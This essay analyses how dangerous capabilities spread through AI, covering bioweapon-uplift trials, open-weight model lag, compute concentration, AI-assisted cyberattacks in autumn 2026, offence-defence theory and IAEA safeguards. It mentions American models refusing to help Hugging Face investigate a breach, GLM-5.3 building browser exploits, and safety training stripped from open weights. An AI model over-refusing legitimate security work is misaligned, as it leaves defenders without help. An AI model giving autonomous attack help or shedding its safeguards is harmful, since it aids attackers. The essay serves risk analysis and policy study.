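The AI company Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people using its model Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for people with only the internet. Partly for this reason, Anthropic released the model in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology,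 but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both classifications were precautions. They show that two companies could no longer demonstrate that their models were safe in this respect, not that the models were dangerous.

The Livermore bomb design showed the same gap between paper and practice. Biologists' use of AI also fits this pattern. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists now acknowledge using LLMs almost as much as specialised AI tools. They widely use LLMs for desk work: literature review, writing and coding.

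These trials take months to run and more months to publish, so their results will always describe models that people have already replaced. The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at most things anyone has measured. A beginner would also still need the materials. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

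### The best AI stays with a few firms

People often say both that AI is spreading to everyone and that a handful of companies control it. Both can be true, because the first claim is usually about a fixed level of ability, which reaches more and more people over time, while the second is usually about the frontier, meaning the best ability anyone has at the time. The frontier keeps advancing, and only organisations with huge computing resources can keep up.

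Those resources are very unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a country that adds none will see its share shrink.

Catching up in AI computing power is hard even for a rich state with plenty of electricity, such as China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest in the country. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest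 AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

The main cause is the supply of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, so their combined computing power will be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest chips, and Chinese versions of these machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until then.

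If building the most capable AI were the only way to obtain a catastrophic capability through AI, that capability would spread much as nuclear weapons did. Few actors would have it, and they would need a scarce machine that outsiders could track.

### A given level spreads within months

Although China is four years behind in chips, its best models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or change the model.

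*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

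The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its developer published the weights, and it grew by a day every day after that because the model stayed the same. Other well-known open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

A general index may not reflect the abilities that matter most for causing harm. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares open and closed models on cybersecurity tests alone. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between two American closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the 6-7 month gap could easily be a month or two longer or shorter.

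In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber capabilities by four months on short tasks that test a single skill and by just under seven months on long simulated attacks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Public benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) may make open models look better than they are, possibly because developers train for them. *How far behind are open models?* collected results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four months further behind closed ones on those with private contents.

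| What was compared | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average of leading open models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
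| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

These measurements of the lag differ, but all are under a year. They probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because they are taken from the date a closed model is released to the public, and a company may have had the model for some time by then.

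Test scores also leave out some of what makes a model useful. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. An attacker who needs an open-weight model to work reliably for days may therefore be further behind than the table suggests.

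### How close is this to a catastrophe?

The most worrying demonstrations so far involve hacking. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Working alone on an isolated system, it built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who opened a malicious web page. The researchers could not get the same result against Chrome.

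AISI tested an older model from the same company, GLM-5.2, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled after about a third of the steps, even though the network had no defenders.

Attacks like these can cost a great deal of money, and a long power or water outage could kill people. But breaking into a company is very far from causing a global catastrophe. No test has shown an AI model, open or closed, giving its user the full means to cause one. The help that has spread so far covers only parts of the work.

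Experts are nonetheless worried about the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks within five years at more than 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger.

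The survey's threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than Bostrom's. A million deaths would qualify, about 1,200 times fewer than his threshold. So would $100 billion in losses, which a few bad cyberattacks might cause without killing anyone. The responses are also opinions about risks for which hardly any data exist. The survey is good evidence that experts expect serious harm from AI misuse, but not of how likely a global catastrophe is.

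### The falling price of AI

A capability can also spread because it becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

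When a model first reaches a new score, the price of matching it falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to get there can charge extra for a while. Two years later, the rate has slowed to closer to fivefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall decline, of five- to tenfold a year, and attributed the decline to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

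All these figures are for the price of using a model. Training a model, which means building it, is a separate and much larger expense that seems to be falling more slowly. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

Lower costs matter most to attackers who need many attempts. In AISI's simulated network attack, one attempt cost about $85 with the previous winter's leading closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Someone with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts with the closed models and 840 with DeepSeek. Falling costs can therefore raise the risk from each actor as well as the number of actors.

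Price is a smaller obstacle in biology, where an answer about a laboratory technique already costs almost nothing. Making that answer a hundred times cheaper does not help someone who can't carry out the technique.

### How a capability gets out

Open release is the fastest way for a capability to reach many people. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weakness or withdraw the model, but none of this works on a copy that someone runs on their own machine. Developers can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly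 as good at hacking* (2026).

The largest open models need more powerful computers than most people own, though anyone can rent such computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

Theft reaches fewer people at first but involves no lag, because a thief who copies the weights of the best model has everything that makes it the best. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still needed reactors and years of work before they could test one. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it. A government that stole a model might keep it to itself, which would add one actor. If a criminal stole it and put it online, the effect would be the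 same as an open release.

A rival can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which gives it some of the benefit of the original research at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of two American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

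Researchers would keep making the same discoveries independently even if nobody stole or copied anything. They read the same papers and try similar ideas, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to find. In October 2026, Google's newest model scored the same on Epoch AI's general index as one of Anthropic's and only slightly below the two leaders. None of these companies can keep an ability scarce for long by hiding its own methods.

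Cheaper computing increases the spread through every other channel, because more people can afford to train a model, run a stolen one or modify an open one. Kembery also noted that efficient methods would let people train capable models on less equipment, or on equipment spread over many places, where regulators would be less likely to notice. Governments can slow this by restricting access to chips, but some chips still get through. Trade data described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

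These channels explain how Chinese developers can follow so closely with so much less computing power. Finding out how to do something takes many failed experiments, and a follower can skip most of them, so a shortage of chips makes it much harder to lead than to follow. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", since closed models keep making new tasks possible and open ones then make those tasks cheap.

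### Months to prepare

Suppose a company releases a closed model that could give a skilled person real help in causing a catastrophe. If open-weight models are six months behind, even perfect safeguards would delay access to that help by only about six months. Anybody could then download a model with the same ability and remove whatever safeguards it had.

The lag that AISI describes as preparation time for defenders is the most time they could have. Testers first have to discover what the new model can do, which might take a month or two. Somebody then has to decide on a response, pay for it and put it in place everywhere that matters. Work on defences that take years, such as replacing old software in hospitals or building vaccine factories, has to start before anyone knows exactly which model will make them necessary.

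Developers can lengthen this period by giving defenders early access. Google gave some partners access to its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public on 13 October, a head start of less than two weeks. Holding a dangerous model back for six months would help much more, but a company in close competition would lose a lot. The extra time would also disappear if a less cautious rival released a similar model.

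The past lag may also be a poor guide to the next one. AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was still well short of them. By October, GLM-5.3 was within two points of one and five points of the other on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This suggests that defenders had only about half a year before open models came close, even after a large jump.

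The cybersecurity lag may not hold for biology, but the limited evidence suggests a similar one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's potentially dangerous biology tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

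### Do open models add much risk?

Many researchers think fears about open models are exaggerated. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. For example, a model that explains how a virus works adds little risk if people can learn this just as well from a library. They found that existing studies were too weak to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

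The laboratory trial supports them on biology, since beginners with AI did no better overall than those with the internet. The study of computer-based biology problems also supports them, because about 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. If closed models also give out such information, removing open models would achieve less than it seems.

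Uren (2026) takes the argument further for hacking in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one of the two closed models behind the jump in April. Uren thought open models had become so good by June that nobody could reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users, so arguing over access to Mythos was pointless.

The weakness of this reasoning is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open model increases the danger by 20 per cent, each increase looks modest, but ten releases multiply the danger by more than six. Uren's argument works only because earlier developers had already released strong models, and it gives little help in judging whether they should have.

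Marginal risk can also change suddenly. An AI system that helps with nine steps out of ten may add almost no risk if no beginner can complete the tenth, but a great deal once it helps with that step too. People who think the risk is small mostly cite studies of models that could not yet help with every step. A developer that misjudged when this change would happen could withdraw a closed model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after a series of serious software flaws came to light in October, when, in his view, the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". He also thought the strain on the people fixing the flaws looked like a sign that the system was working. The wave of attacks that autumn involved both open and closed models, so it does not show how much the open models contributed.

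Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. People can run these models without sending medical or business data to another company, and safety researchers need access to the weights for some of their work. Security teams also use open models to investigate attacks. Axios reports that when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

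## Can defences keep pace with the spread?

Thousands of people being able to release a deadly virus would be much less dangerous if almost every outbreak died out. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) accounts for this by counting only actors who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. A good enough defence therefore lowers that count, even though people keep their skills and equipment.

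Defences keep pace only if the share of attempts that get through falls at least as fast as the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows. Suppose 10,000 people have the means, and a defence stops 99 per cent of their attempts. The risk is then the same as from 100 people facing no defence. If the number of people grows tenfold, the defence has to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to keep the risk from rising.

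Repeated attempts make defence harder. Someone who can try 100 times against a defence that stops 99 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless early failures expose them.

### What the offence–defence balance measures

The offence–defence balance is the cost of doing harm relative to the cost of preventing or absorbing it. Scholars first applied the idea to invasions. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

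But a better defence does not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter each other, and any wars they fight are large. When offence has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This reasoning applies only to rival states.

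Defenders can win even when defence costs far more than attack. If an attack costs $100,000 and the defence against it costs $10 billion, the world could easily pay, since it produces more than $100 trillion a year. Far more people also want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The difference in cost becomes a serious problem if every new kind of attack requires another $10 billion.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually shifts the balance between offence and defence much, partly because estimated rates of death in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons support this objection because they gave attackers an enormous advantage, yet no state has used one in war since 1945.

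### When both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defence can shift even if neither side invents anything new. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show this with a model in which an attacker and a defender both search for software flaws, one to exploit them and the other to fix them. A flaw that only the attacker knows about is called a zero day.

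Let N be the number of flaws in the software, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If both search at random, the defender will have missed a fraction 1 − D/N of the attacker's finds. So:

expected number of zero days = A × (1 − D/N)

With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days for an attacker who finds the same number | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero day |
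|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

When attacker and defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, extra effort helps the defender, because fewer remain that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go round it, as Germany did in 1940 when it invaded France through Belgium.

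If AI makes it easier for everyone to search for software flaws, it may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides used similar tools and found the same flaws. They might never benefit if programmers added flaws faster than anyone could find them.

The averages in the table also hide a problem, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed.

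Having many attackers makes this worse. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which the defender finds 90 and each attacker finds only ten. One attacker has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. Fifty attackers would probably find all ten missed flaws, even if none of them is more skilled than the first. The defender has to get much closer to finding every flaw as the number of attackers grows.

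### Building the defences first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can be useful even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, because the order still matters. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises against working on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium easier to enrich. He recommends work on tools for monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

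Telling the two kinds of technology apart in advance is the step most likely to fail. Sotos imagines hospitals that routinely treat cancer patients with individually written genetic programs delivered by viruses. That would greatly help patients, but it could also give about a million people daily practice in engineering viruses.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a related programme called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He favours rapid progress, but wants most of it in technologies that protect people, preferably without giving a central authority more power. Coinlive reports that he also proposes making the developers, providers and users of AI legally liable for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into computer hardware. Such a pause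 would require a lot of central coordination, so the programme is not entirely decentralised.

The weakest step in defensive accelerationism is getting somebody to pay for the defences. Suppose an air filter costs an office $100 and prevents $40 of illness among its staff and $300 among everyone they would have infected. The filter is well worth buying for society as a whole, but the office would lose $60 on it. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of this kind of safety, and that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that people might abandon defensive accelerationism if their incentives ran against it.

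Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that endanger others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax would be hard to set for a harm that has never happened. Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can lose only what it owns and none could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Some people in AI safety argue that governments must stop advanced AI from spreading because terrorists could misuse it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that this is unrealistic and would lead towards authoritarian controls. She would rather make good use of what she calls "adaptation buffers". Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes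 widely accessible.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. They say society should also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. For a hospital, this could mean keeping paper records and spare generators as well as stopping hackers.

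The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas copying an AI model requires no comparably scarce material.

Toner's approach is most likely to fail when organisations need to deploy defences. Open-weight AI models lag the best closed ones by only a few months, and many organisations may do nothing until an attack hurts them or a similar one.

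A late defence is still worth having. Suppose a capability spreads after six months and the defence takes eleven, leaving people exposed for five months. If the risk is 3 per cent a year, the total risk over that time is about 1.3 per cent. If the defence were five years late, the total would be 14 per cent. Restricting access for longer would shorten the exposure, so Toner's buffers and some of the controls she criticises could work well together. But defenders would face the same problem again with each new dangerous capability.

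### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It saw this rise even though software should be one of the easiest things to defend, because a developer can send a fix to a billion devices at almost no cost per copy.

According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used programs that direct AI models to search for and exploit weaknesses. Developers originally made these programs for security teams to test their own systems, which shows how hard it is to separate protective technologies from dangerous ones. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

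The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The programs were also noisy and so easy to detect, though later ones may not be.

The balance had therefore not shifted hopelessly towards attackers, but many defenders were not using the defences they had. Even hackers linked to governments often exploited flaws that already had fixes, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this out because it assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once the defender finds it. In practice, publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

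The NCSC's judgement covers only attacks it knows about, and it would be most likely to miss a quiet attack through an unknown flaw. Calling attacks "preventable" also assumes that organisations will do things they have put off for years. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that for decades people had "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

Attackers can also automate more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an explanation from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. An attacking program can easily check whether it has broken in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending program often can't check whether it has succeeded, and a bad fix can shut down the company it was meant to protect. So a person has to approve each risky change, which takes time.

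The NCSC expects defenders to keep an advantage in the longer run because they control their own systems and can change them, but it warned that this advantage is "not a given". A trial of AI on British government systems found hundreds of possible security problems, and the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

Defenders may not have long to prepare. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that the NCSC wanted organisations to install fixes within hours. Good practice is therefore becoming more demanding.

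### Defences against a pathogen

Vaccines reach people much more slowly than software fixes reach computers. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. The first person outside a trial received the Pfizer vaccine eleven months later, and it took most of another year for half the world's people to get a first dose of any Covid vaccine. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready 100 days after identifying a new threat.

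Even 100 days could be too long. If a virus has infected 100 people and the number of infections doubles every five days, it will reach a billion in about 116 days unless something slows it. If nobody notices until 10,000 people have caught it, only 83 days remain. In this example, early detection would gain about a month. One way to detect an outbreak early is to sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything growing quickly, which can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

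Protective equipment can work from the first day of a pandemic if people already have it. Masks that meet the American N95 standard filter out at least 95 per cent of test particles, though air can leak in around the edges. If a reusable mask costs $30, masks for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. That is a small cost for protection against a pandemic that might otherwise stop food and electricity supplies.

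Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can make indoor air safer. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, preventing slightly more than two thirds of those infections is enough to make an outbreak shrink. Equipping most of the world's buildings would take years, so the work has to start well before an attack. The equipment would also reduce ordinary influenza, which makes the cost easier to justify.

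Physical defences such as masks and cleaner air work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified, whereas a vaccine usually has to match its target. They do much less against pathogens that spread through food, touch or insects. The best protection is probably to use these defences to slow an outbreak while scientists make a vaccine.

### Why nuclear defence has lagged

No country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. One reason is that a single warhead can destroy a city, so a defence that would be excellent against ordinary bombs is not nearly good enough. Attackers can also add decoys.

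Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missiles fired at a warship, and the same arithmetic can illustrate the problem of defending cities. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires k interceptors at each missile, an average of 0.1^k of the missiles get through. To keep that to one missile on average, the defender needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100 and 3,000 against 1,000.

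If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, twice as many missiles get through. The defender would eventually gain the advantage if it could fill the sky with interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is feasible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

A partial defence can also make a first strike more tempting. With 200 of these interceptors, a country attacked by 1,000 missiles could stop only about 180. But if it struck first and left its enemy with 100 missiles, it could fire two interceptors at each, and on average only one missile would get through. The enemy might therefore see the defence as preparation for an attack. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, in a treaty that the United States left in 2002.

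Missile defence is more promising against a new nuclear state with ten missiles than against Russia. It might therefore reduce the danger from the spread of nuclear weapons while worsening relations between the largest nuclear powers. It would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

### Why an invented defence may still fail

A theoretical defence does not reduce the number of dangerous actors. Sotos points out that, unless people can be widely vaccinated beforehand, defenders must detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer the remedy before the pathogen takes hold. If each of these seven steps has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the chance that all of them do is only 48 per cent.

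Leaders also have to decide to use the defence soon enough, and an attacker might target them or the way they make decisions. Letting everyone decide for themselves would avoid that, but Sotos thinks it would require more trust in the public than any government has shown. People may also refuse protection. In his hospital example, cancer patients might reject a vaccine against the virus used to treat them, because it would stop the treatment from working.

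The number of possible attacks also makes defence difficult. The influenza A genome has about 14,000 genetic letters, which allows about 880 million variants that differ in just two of them. Only a small fraction would work differently as viruses, but that could still be many to defend against. If each attack required its own defence, the world could remain vulnerable even if scientists countered every attack in turn.

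Sotos suggests starting work on defences early because they may take longer to build than the risk takes to become unacceptable. If 10,000 very trustworthy people gained the means to end civilisation, the total risk could still reach 1 per cent in about ten years. A government that wants to stay below 1 per cent, and expects a defence to take fifteen years to build and deploy, would need to start before those people gain the capability.

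### Could there be a weapon with no defence?

Sotos also suggests that some attacks may be impossible to defend against. Cooper reached a similar conclusion from a computer science theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of invasive, self-replicating software. If the theorem applied to biology, no medical treatment could stop every possible pathogen.

Sotos isn't sure that it applies. Even if it did, people could survive without a treatment that works against everything. An air filter can catch a particle without anyone having to identify it, and an outbreak dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

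Thought experiments such as Bostrom's "easy nukes" assume that there is no adequate defence. Nielsen describes another case, an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could start a fire that spread across the planet.

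Nobody has shown that a weapon that is both easy to make and impossible to defend against is possible on Earth. If such a weapon is possible, the only protection will be to stop people from using it.

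## What would monitoring have to detect, and what would it cost?

Stopping people from using a weapon requires noticing their preparations in time. A state that wants plutonium needs a reactor and a chemical plant. Both take years to build and are visible in satellite pictures. A firm that trains a leading AI model needs a data centre that may use as much electricity as a city. Someone growing a virus might need only a room, and it would look much the same if they were making a vaccine.

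The method of monitoring also depends on the number of actors. Inspectors can get to know a few dozen governments or firms and visit them repeatedly. Millions of homes are too many to visit, so monitoring individuals requires an automatic way of picking out suspects, and any such method will sometimes pick the wrong people.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its checks, known as safeguards, are mostly bookkeeping backed by physical measurement:

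1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the building with the design, since an extra pipe or room could let somebody remove material unseen.
2. The plant's operator records everything that arrives or leaves. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, count items and measure some of them.
3. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. If a seal is intact, inspectors needn't measure the contents again.
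4. At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out how much is missing.

The last step is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA's glossary also estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. The inspectors' target for detecting a loss depends on the kind of material.

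| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

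The target is too slow for the most dangerous materials. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished the bomb parts weeks before the next inspection. It would still have to assemble the bomb, and the estimates assume that it had already built and tested everything else. Even so, safeguards at such a site may reveal a theft only after it is too late to prevent a bomb.

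Nuclear material is also hard to measure accurately enough at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 per cent, the possible error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Somebody could take 8 kg in small amounts over the year and the accounts would still seem to balance, so inspectors at such a plant depend heavily on cameras and seals.

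Nuclear verification is cheap by the standards of international security. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to it for 2026, about two euro cents per person on Earth. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. The budget excludes what states and plant operators spend on their own records and what intelligence agencies spend looking for secret sites. The budget has also stopped growing in nominal terms, while the amount of material under safeguards keeps rising.

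### What the inspectors caught and missed

The worst failure came to light in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and found it in order. Their job was mainly to confirm that declarations were correct, and they had little power to look for anything Iraq had left out.

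The agency then began looking for undeclared material as well. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors now also map the routes by which each state could get enough material for a bomb. They give most attention to routes that would take two years or less or involve the most sensitive materials.

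Monitoring still does not fully cover every state. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states but reached a conclusion about only 175. The other 15 had an old form of agreement, meant for states with little or no nuclear material, that suspends inspectors' right to check.

Inspectors have also had successes. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it admitted. They later found traces of undeclared nuclear material in Iran, as the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board noted. But detection is useful only if somebody can act on it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

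Inspectors could see much less of Iran's nuclear programme after governments acted against it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is about ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but five months after the bombing began they had still not seen it.

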